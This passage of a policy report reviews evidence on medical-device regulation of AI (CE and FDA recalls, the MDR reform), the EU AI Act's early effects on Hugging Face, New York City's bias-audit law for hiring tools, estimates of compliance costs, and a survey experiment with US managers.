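The 85 older products had also had three more years to attract research, and hospitals were using AI more, which gave researchers more chances to study it. Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*, surveyed Dutch radiology departments. In 2020, 14 of the 43 that responded used AI, and in 2022, 23 of 33 did. Reported installations rose from 19 to 68. Departments that use AI may have been more likely to respond, but the growth is large.

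Product age probably does not explain the whole increase in published evidence. Judging from Antonissen and colleagues' figures, about half of the 88 newly listed products had published evidence in 2023, compared with 36% of all products in 2020. Most of the 2020 products were also fairly new, as about two-thirds of those with a known launch date had launched since January 2018. New products therefore seem to have become better documented, although most of the 88 probably launched before the MDR applied.

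The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in 2017, four years before it took effect, so companies may have started clinical studies to prepare for it. Growing competition and more demanding customers would also have encouraged companies to start such studies.

A better test would compare products of the same age and purpose, some certified under the old directive and some under the MDR. Researchers could also compare class I programs with near-identical competitors in class IIa to see whether an outside assessor makes a difference. Some of the necessary data exist. *How AI should be used in radiology*, a study of how companies describe the intended use of their products, recorded the risk class and applicable regulation for 139 CE-marked programs.

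Fewer new products also reached the market. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 launches in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only 4 in 2022. They attribute the fall to the MDR's more complex, slower and costlier certification and to a saturated market that had become less attractive to investors. Some companies may also have hurried to launch in 2020, before the stricter rules applied, which would make the later fall look steeper. The launch counts don't show whether the MDR mainly kept out poorly tested programs, which would have benefited patients, or mainly delayed good ones, which would have left them worse off.

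### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Safety problems after approval are closer to what matters to patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to US recall records. A US recall can mean correcting a device, for example with a software fix, or removing it from use.

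Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

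*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled by August 2024. It then estimated the likelihood of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no reported safety problems.

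| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Share recalled | Estimated one-year risk for the typical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

Devices without a study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one. After adjustment, their risk was only about a third higher, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. For devices with no information, the hazard ratio (the relative rate of recall at any given time) was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

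Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but 2.1% of standalone programs. A scanner can overheat or have a faulty cable, and a clinical study of its AI might not reveal either fault. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so their results may overstate the danger of lacking a clinical study.

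They did, however, adjust for whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, which Ren and colleagues did not. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. An analysis that included both factors would be more convincing than either study. Both studies also used the same FDA list, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The existence of a study may not mean much either. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the same 903 devices and found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Details of the study's design were published for only four of those 13, results by sex for one, and results by age for two.

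### Recalls also depend on who is looking

A faulty program is recalled only if someone notices the fault and reports it. Suppose two programs each miss one stroke in twenty. One runs in 400 hospitals that regularly compare its results with patients' final diagnoses, and the other runs in five hospitals that never check. The first program is far more likely to be recalled, although the two are equally dangerous to each patient.

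This may explain part of the gap between listed companies and others. Large companies probably sell more devices and have more staff handling complaints. Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that investors push listed companies to launch too early. Adjusting recall counts for the number of patients scanned would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012), a review of research on the US and EU systems, describes an analysis of UK safety warnings from before the MDR. Manufacturers' warnings rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Companies had probably begun to report problems that they would previously have handled quietly, since devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years.

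Low recall rates are weak evidence that approved AI is safe. If a program misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and perhaps nobody will trace the error to the software. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

All the devices in these studies had passed the FDA's process, so the studies can't show how much harm that process prevents. They are more useful for deciding what the FDA should require. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients before sale, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data.

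### Do patients benefit?

Very few approved AI devices have been shown to improve patient outcomes. Of 1,357 AI medical devices cleared, only three had been tested on patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Trials that measure patient outcomes are slow and expensive, and not every product needs one. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough for a program that takes over a measurement from a radiologist, since further trials would mainly raise its price.

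Breast screening has the best evidence so far. Antonissen and colleagues point to two large studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, in which radiologists found more cancers when they used AI. Both studies tested programs that already had a CE mark. Approval had not depended on these results, but it had made the programs available to the screening services that took part. Requiring such studies before sale would give patients more protection, but it might keep some useful products off the market.

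### Devices approved first in Europe

Before the MDR, the EU generally approved risky devices earlier than the US and on less evidence. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 newly CE-marked heart devices. The devices reached the EU market three to seven years before the US market, and only seven also had FDA approval.

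Patients in Europe could benefit from new devices sooner, but were also exposed sooner to any that did not work. In 2016 Thomas Hwang and colleagues reported in the BMJ that devices approved first in the EU were more likely to have later safety alerts or recalls than those approved first in the US. This suggests that demanding more evidence before sale can prevent harm. But companies may have taken their riskier devices to the EU first because its rules were easier to meet, in which case the devices themselves would partly explain the difference.

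The result is also weak evidence about current medical AI. The MDR has since raised the EU's requirements, and most AI devices in the US go through 510(k) clearance, which is much less demanding than the full approval that high-risk heart devices usually need.

### Delays and withdrawals under the MDR

Stricter assessment had drawbacks. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the reform of the device rules, reports that shortages emerged after the 2017 regulations began to apply and that manufacturers withdrew critical devices from the market. Extending the transitional periods eased the shortages for a time, but a Commission evaluation in 2024 and 2025 found structural problems that affected innovation, the supply of devices and the competitiveness of EU manufacturers.

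The Council's report does not include waiting times, the number of devices withdrawn, or whether any of those were AI devices. A company might withdraw an old device because it could not show that the device was safe, or because certification cost more than a small market would return. Only the first kind of withdrawal makes patients safer. Delay may hurt software developers more than makers of surgical instruments, because a program can be outdated by the time it is certified.

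In May 2026 the Commission adopted an implementing regulation meant to make conformity assessment more predictable, transparent and consistent. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, welcomed the regulation in *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026).

The Commission has proposed lower fees for small manufacturers, but several governments fear that this could threaten the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small companies themselves. The AI Act could run into the same difficulties the EU has had with the MDR, because it will also need notified bodies with expertise that is in short supply.

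### The pending reform

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both device regulations. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the risk classes for some devices, end fixed five-year recertification and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable. A program moved to a lower class might no longer need a notified body under the device rules, in which case it would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act's product route.

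Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 8 December 2026. They also want to end routine recertification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). Higher-risk devices such as artificial heart valves would be reassessed once, five years after their first assessment. This is nearly the opposite of the temporary clearances that Lee and colleagues recommend for AI.

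RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament has not yet adopted its position. In June, it was aiming to vote in early 2027. Negotiations with the Council would follow.

The Commission's proposed reform would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where the Act applies only through the sector's own rules. Parliament supported the same move during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, but the Council preferred to keep both sets of rules and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, so medical devices remain in Section A for now. If the reform passes with this change before the Act's high-risk duties start in August 2028, those duties may never apply directly to medical devices.

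Manufacturers argue that the AI Act would duplicate existing checks. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a program that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its developer must already show that it works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. Health Action International, a campaign group, replied in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that loosening the Act's requirements for medical devices would leave them labelled "high-risk" without meaningful duties.

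Much depends on what the EU would write into the device rules. The MDR already covers clinical evidence and monitoring, so assessing those again would probably add little. But it has nothing close to the AI Act's detailed requirements for representative training data and bias testing, and training data is among the subjects that makers of approved products disclose least about. In June, several governments supported a single framework for medical AI, while some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within it.

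In its December position, the Council promises to streamline the rules for AI devices. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* statement of the same day warns that the position would lead to fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association represents German testing companies, which earn money from such checks. It proposes keeping the requirements but checking manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety less often or less extensively, at a lower cost.

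## What have developers done under the AI rules already in force?

No study has measured how the AI Act's conformity assessments affect developers, because nobody has to carry one out until December 2027. The closest evidence from AI regulation comes from the parts of the Act that already apply, and from New York City, where since July 2023 employers have needed a yearly bias audit to use some hiring software.

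Neither the EU rules now in force nor New York's law closely matches a conformity-assessment requirement for developers. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, when transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content also began to apply. None of these duties requires a conformity assessment before sale. New York's law does require an assessment, but the duty falls on employers that use the software, not on the companies that develop it.

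### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched for references to the Act in public content on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and demonstration apps. The search covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to issue fines. The data included more than 4.2 million repository cards (pages where owners describe their uploads), about a million discussions, and over 70 million commits (saved changes with a short description).

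They searched for the Act's name, number and abbreviation. Two researchers then independently read and labelled every match, and agreed 96% of the time. Most of the false matches came from "AIA", which is also the language code for Arosi.

Removing these left 1,394 cards (0.033% of the total), 41 discussions and 132 commits. About four-fifths of the cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners claimed to comply, and others told users in the EU that compliance was the users' responsibility. Few owners explained what they had done to comply.

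In nine cards, the owners argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One said its model was trained with too little computing power to count as a general-purpose model, but the threshold it cited comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, not the Act. Another labelled its release "UNCERTIFIED" because no authority existed that could confer conformity. For most high-risk uses, providers assess conformity themselves, so no authority will confer it.

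### Signs of changed products

There is little evidence on Hugging Face that the AI Act has changed what developers build. The clearest case is Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. In one discussion, its developer said it had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly to tidy up its model range and partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements due in 2026. The Act therefore seems to have influenced the decision, but the developer may have wanted to drop these older models anyway, and retiring them does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

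Of the 132 commits, 63 concerned compliance statements or changes made to comply. Some described technical work, such as a change meant to meet the Act's audit-trail requirements. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read the descriptions but not the code, so it is unclear how much the software changed.

Developers have also built tools to help others comply. Of the 171 demonstration apps whose cards mention the Act, 75 offer such a tool, for example one that checks documentation for gaps. These tools could spread good practice cheaply, but they could also produce convincing paperwork for a system that nobody has tested properly. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 mainstream checkers and warns that relying on them may foster a "false sense of compliance". Small developers without a lawyer are the most likely to rely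 on them.

Pressure from other users has been weak. In fifteen discussions, users alleged that someone was violating the Act, but one user started ten of these discussions, and others reported that user as a spammer in three.

### Why silence does not prove non-compliance

A developer can follow the Act without mentioning it, for example by publishing a training-data summary using the EU's template. Many uploads are probably not general-purpose models, and providers of free, open-source models have to supply only the copyright policy and the training-data summary unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Companies may also deal with legal questions elsewhere. The search excluded private and restricted repositories and text in languages other than English.

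Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still consider the current documentation inadequate and want Hugging Face to provide templates and automatic checks. The 0.033% figure is weak evidence for that view, because the Act does not require a card to mention it. The cards that do mention the Act are stronger evidence. Their owners chose to address it, but most gave readers no way to check their claims.

Two other studies, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise, looked at what documentation contains rather than whether it names the Act. Kapitsaki (2026) checked 11,682 cards for popular datasets against requirements related to Article 10, on data governance. Only 3.47% described where the data came from, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues (2025) scored 100 model cards against the documentation requirements in Annex IV. The cards usually gave technical details but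 largely lacked information on safety and how to interpret the model's behaviour.

These low scores do not show that developers are breaking the law, because Article 10 and Annex IV do not apply yet, will bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the technical documentation need not be public. Researchers could use the scores as a baseline and repeat both studies in 2029 to see whether the cards have improved.

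They also point out that a company that builds a hiring program on a public dataset will have to explain where its data came from, and in most cases the dataset's card will not help. If such companies begin to choose only well-documented datasets, the Act could improve the work of dataset creators it does not regulate. There is weak evidence that documentation follows demand. In an earlier study that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads. But popular datasets may also come from organisations with more staff to write documentation, and good documentation may itself attract users.

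### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to a working assessment requirement for hiring software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

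The employer has to hire an independent auditor, who calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects Black applicants half as often as white ones can comply by publishing that result, although it may still violate other anti-discrimination laws.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. If two employers rank applicants with the same program, the one that gives the ranking more weight than anything else needs an audit, while the one that gives the ranking and an interview equal weight does not, and applicants have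 no way of telling which employer needs one.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how well the law worked for people looking for jobs. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, as well as their profiles on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the students' findings and inviting employers to correct mistakes, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

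Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the employers without a published audit broke the law. Such an employer might not use a tool of this kind, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, have sent its notices by email, or have put the report where nobody could find it. It might also have had an audit and not published the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

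The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. It also dates from the law's first five months. But a larger search a year later had a similar result. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

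### What the published audits reveal

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.80, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold in the US. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.80. The two results are more compatible than they look, because one counts individual ratios and the other counts audits with at least one low ratio. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each independently has a 2.3% chance of being low, the audit has about a 37% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

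The published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study in which people in the audit industry reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80 for at least one group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then did not publish the audit. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

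Missing data are another reason for doubt. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in some audits it was unknown for most of them. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 400 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.80, but there are another 200 applicants whose sex is unknown. The true ratio is 0.67 if all 200 are women the tool rejected, because it then selected 400 of 1,200 women, and 1 if all 200 are women it selected. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 in the worst case, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others.

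Even with complete data, an audit can miss disparities in whom an employer selects. For tools that score applicants, auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers choose their own cutoffs. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, for example, 51% of the men and 49% of the women might score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 0.96, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, it might select 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.67.

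The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may use artificial test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. In one of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not have measured how the tool treats people.

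Some companies nevertheless presented their results as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

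### Did employers or developers change anything?

The law has led some companies to measure something they might not have otherwise. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers who avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

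These employers changed their working practices by replacing the tool with recruiters, but this could have made hiring either fairer or less fair. Employers don't have to publish selection rates for human reviewers, so there are no figures to compare with the tool's.

Evidence that employers repeat their testing is mixed. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year a tool remains in use. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools or posted the new report elsewhere. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, so the second audit may have largely repeated the first.

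It is also hard to tell whether the tools improved, because many reports did not identify the version of the tool. A better ratio in 2024 could reflect a redesigned program, different applicants or a different choice of data. Wright and colleagues concluded that it was impossible to know whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

### An agency that found one problem

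In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. DLA Piper reports that the city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office, which was available to help.

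The city also checked only companies that had at least tried to comply. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. An employer that used a hiring tool but published no audit would not have been on those lists.

The city depended on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Fixing the phone line might not help much, since applicants rarely know whether a program ranked them, let alone whether the employer gave its ranking more weight than the interview.

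The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because an agency that relies on complaints will have little evidence either way if the people affected cannot see the violation. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

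Enforcement may have become stricter since. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that relies heavily on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But in August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still referred to "quiet enforcement activity" under Local Law 144, and warned employers not to take this as a sign of safety. All of these lawyers advise companies on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so they have a commercial reason to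 stress the risk of enforcement.

### When publishing a bad result is riskier than hiding it

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer considering only this fine would save money by skipping the audit if the chance of paying the maximum was below about 4%. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the maximum could be much higher.

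Rejected applicants and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law could also use a bad published audit result, such as a ratio of 0.60, as evidence against the employer. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine, so Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may advise clients to break the city's law. A safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability for results they disclose, could weaken the incentive to violate it, but could also leave applicants with less protection against a tool publicly shown to be unfair.

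Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims, as Cunningham and Witt explain. That gives employers a reason to test and to keep the results, but not to publish them.

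### A duty on users and a gate before sale

The AI Act will regulate the same kind of software in a different way.

| | Local Law 144 | AI Act, for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obtain or carry out the assessment | The employer | The provider |
| When | Every year while the tool is in use | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification |
| Who assesses | An independent auditor | The provider itself |
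| What the assessment covers | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Data, accuracy, human oversight, risk management and the other requirements |
| Result needed to pass | None | The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| What the public can see | A summary of the audit | An entry in the EU database |

Putting the duty on the provider should avoid some of New York's problems. The provider has the model and the training data, which New York's auditors often struggled to obtain from vendors. One assessment covers every customer, so authorities have fewer companies to check. Whether the Act applies depends mainly on the provider's intended use for the system, not on how much weight each employer gives to a score. Wright and colleagues recommend a similar change to New York's law.

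The Act still leaves room for null compliance. A provider can decide that its program is not high-risk, much as an employer in New York can claim that a score does not count for enough in its hiring decisions to fall under the law. But the provider still has to register the system, which gives inspectors a list of companies to question, something New York's agency does not have. A provider that neither registers nor carries out an assessment would be harder to find, though authorities could compare the hiring software on sale with the database.

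New York's approach has advantages over the EU's. Its audits can use data on employers' actual applicants, while a provider that assesses a new program before sale may have only test data. New York also requires an outside auditor and a public result. One of the audits used random numbers, which nobody could have discovered without the published reports. Under the AI Act, a provider of hiring software could make the same mistake in its internal check, and only an authority that asked for the file could notice.

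A duty on users can also affect developers indirectly, because employers may ask vendors for help with their audits. Within a month of the law taking effect, Wright and colleagues found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that the law does not cover. These vendors presumably expected an audit to help them sell. That incentive depends on customers believing they need an audit, and most of the employers that answered the researchers thought they didn't need one.

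## What do developers say it costs, and how do they plan to respond?

Much of the debate about the cost of the AI Act goes back to one study that predates the Act. Its researchers estimated the cost of each compliance task, so their figures also indicate how much new work they expected developers to do. In surveys and consultations, companies have said how they intend to respond, but they may act differently once the rules apply.

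### The Commission's estimates

The European Commission paid the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate the costs. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the example of an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. The researchers listed the tasks for each requirement, assumed a number of hours and multiplied by a wage of €32 an hour. Including extra staff and outside services, they estimated a cost of €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

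The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment used the same figures but put the maximum at about €10,000 per system, because it treated two of the five requirements separately.

| Requirement | Estimated cost | Included in the €10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | No, because companies following standard practice already do this |
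| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the cost falls mostly on the system's users |

The Commission then reduced the maximum by about a third, to €6,000–7,000, because developers would do some of the remaining work anyway.

These deductions also affect how much safety the Act can be expected to add. The Act will cost developers little if they already test accuracy and robustness well, but it will also change little of that work. Complying will cost other developers more and could improve their systems more. It would therefore be inconsistent to argue both that the Act is cheap because developers already do the work and that it will transform how they do it.

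Neither figure includes the cost of a quality management system. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000–330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said they left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. The impact assessment makes that argument for companies whose products already need outside assessment, and for makers of remote face recognition. A start-up that sells hiring software belongs to neither group, but Article 17 requires it to have a quality management system.

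The two documents also differ on what an outside assessment costs. The supporting study estimated €16,800 if the product already undergoes another assessment and €23,000 if it does not, including the developer's own paperwork. The higher figure may contain an error, since the notified body's itemised fees add up to €14,400, not the €18,200 the study gives as their total. The Commission expected a notified body to charge €3,000–7,500 per product, plus the cost of auditing the quality management system. The per-product fee would pay for one to two and a half days of reading documents, whereas the study's estimate included about 19 hours of testing. An assessment at the Commission's price would be much less likely to find a fault the developer had missed.

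### Too high or too low?

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a paper by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, put the Act's total cost to European businesses and consumers at more than €30 billion by 2025, and the cost to a small business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, defending its own study, called these figures grossly exaggerated. The €30 billion seems to apply the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The €400,000 is roughly the highest set-up cost for a quality management system plus a year's maintenance, so it is a reasonable upper estimate for a company starting from nothing, but too high for one that already has such a system.

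Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, used a similar amount, €400,000, to argue that compliance would cut an average small or medium-sized company's profits by 40% (Voss, 2022). He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, or €1 million in profit. But most of the €400,000 is a one-off expense. In later years, maintaining the system would take about 7% of that profit.

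The estimates per system are also probably too low. Most experts at a workshop held for the supporting study said €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. They also expected testing to cost more than the researchers had assumed, because there were no common procedures for it. The researchers assumed that the paperwork for an outside assessment would take 150 hours, a figure taken from the time needed to document a laptop.

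Serious testing can quickly exceed the estimate. The developer of the hypothetical CV program described earlier had recruiters judge 10,000 applicants. At one minute per CV and €32 an hour, that alone would cost about €5,300, nearly twice the estimate for all the data work.

The Commission has since accepted that several of its original estimates could be too low, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

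The cost to the whole economy depends on the share of AI systems that are high-risk, which the Commission assumed to be 5–15%. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 628 German AI start-ups and found a significantly higher share, though start-ups may not be typical of the market. A higher share would mean that more small companies have to pay, but it would not change the cost of any one product.

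### One product or fifty

Intellera (2022), a consultancy, objected that the supporting study calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market. But some costs are the same however much a company sells, so they burden small companies most.

The table uses the study's figures and spreads the higher set-up cost for a quality management system over five years. It assumes a company with fifty products can use the same system for all of them.

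| Yearly cost per product | Company with one product | Company with fifty products |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €66,000 | €1,320 |
| Maintaining it | €71,400 | €1,428 |
| Meeting the requirements for the product | €29,277 | €29,277 |
| Total | €166,677 | €32,025 |

If each product brings in €500,000 a year, compliance costs the small company 33% of its revenue and the large one 6%. The real gap is probably smaller, because a company with fifty products needs a larger quality management system than a company with one, and the simplified rules of July 2026 should reduce the cost for small companies. A company that already has a suitable system would avoid most of the set-up cost.

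The quality management system accounts for more than four-fifths of the small company's bill. A company with €100,000 to spend on compliance might write the procedures first, because an inspector will ask for them, and have little left for testing. Participants in the study's workshop suggested letting small companies share the cost of quality management through common platforms, or subsidising their tests, as Singapore does.

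### What US managers said they would do

The best evidence on how managers react to AI rules comes from a randomised experiment in the United States, reported in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), which was published in a law and economics journal. An earlier version by the same researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), describes the set-up in detail. In August 2019 they recruited managers online from healthcare, transport and retail companies with at least 50 employees. After they excluded unsuitable and careless respondents, 1,245 managers remained.

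Each manager read a short text about the spread of AI, followed by one of five paragraphs chosen at random:

- **A proposed general law:** The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to disclose how they developed their AI systems and report the effects on safety, accuracy and bias to a government agency.
- **The industry's own regulator:** Healthcare managers, for example, read that the FDA aimed to examine AI products before sale and approve later changes.
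- **Existing law:** Companies could already be liable for negligent or discriminatory uses of AI.
- **Data privacy:** A new Californian law would require companies to disclose how they used and stored personal data.
- **No regulation:** Managers in the control group read that they would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and transparency.

Because the control group also read about safety, any difference between the groups should come from the mention of regulation. All four texts about regulation led managers to attach more importance to safety. Only the text about the industry's regulator clearly increased their concern about bias, and none increased their concern about layoffs.

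The managers also divided up a hypothetical AI budget. Those who read about the proposed general law gave 3 percentage points more to developing an AI strategy, which received about 15% on average. The increase came mainly out of the budgets for training employees and buying AI packages from vendors. Information about regulation also made managers plan to hire more managers, but had no consistent effect on their plans to hire technical staff.

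On average, managers expected to use AI in 3.4 business processes the following year. Reading about the general law reduced this by 0.55, or 16%. The reduction was at least as large among managers who were only reminded of existing law, so managers may have been reacting to the thought of being sued rather than to new requirements. The text about the industry's own regulator had no clear effect on adoption. Most of the reduction came from companies with revenue below $10 million.

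The researchers interpret the shift towards strategy as a sign that regulation makes companies think. It could also be an early sign of symbolic compliance, since companies can add plans and managers more easily than they can improve their tests. The experiment did not ask managers what they would test or whether they would delay a release, so it cannot show which interpretation is right. Most respondents were also deciding whether to use AI, not how to develop it. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* acknowledges that the experiment measured intentions. A change of a few points in an online survey that took about seven minutes may not carry over to real budget decisions.

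### How companies are preparing

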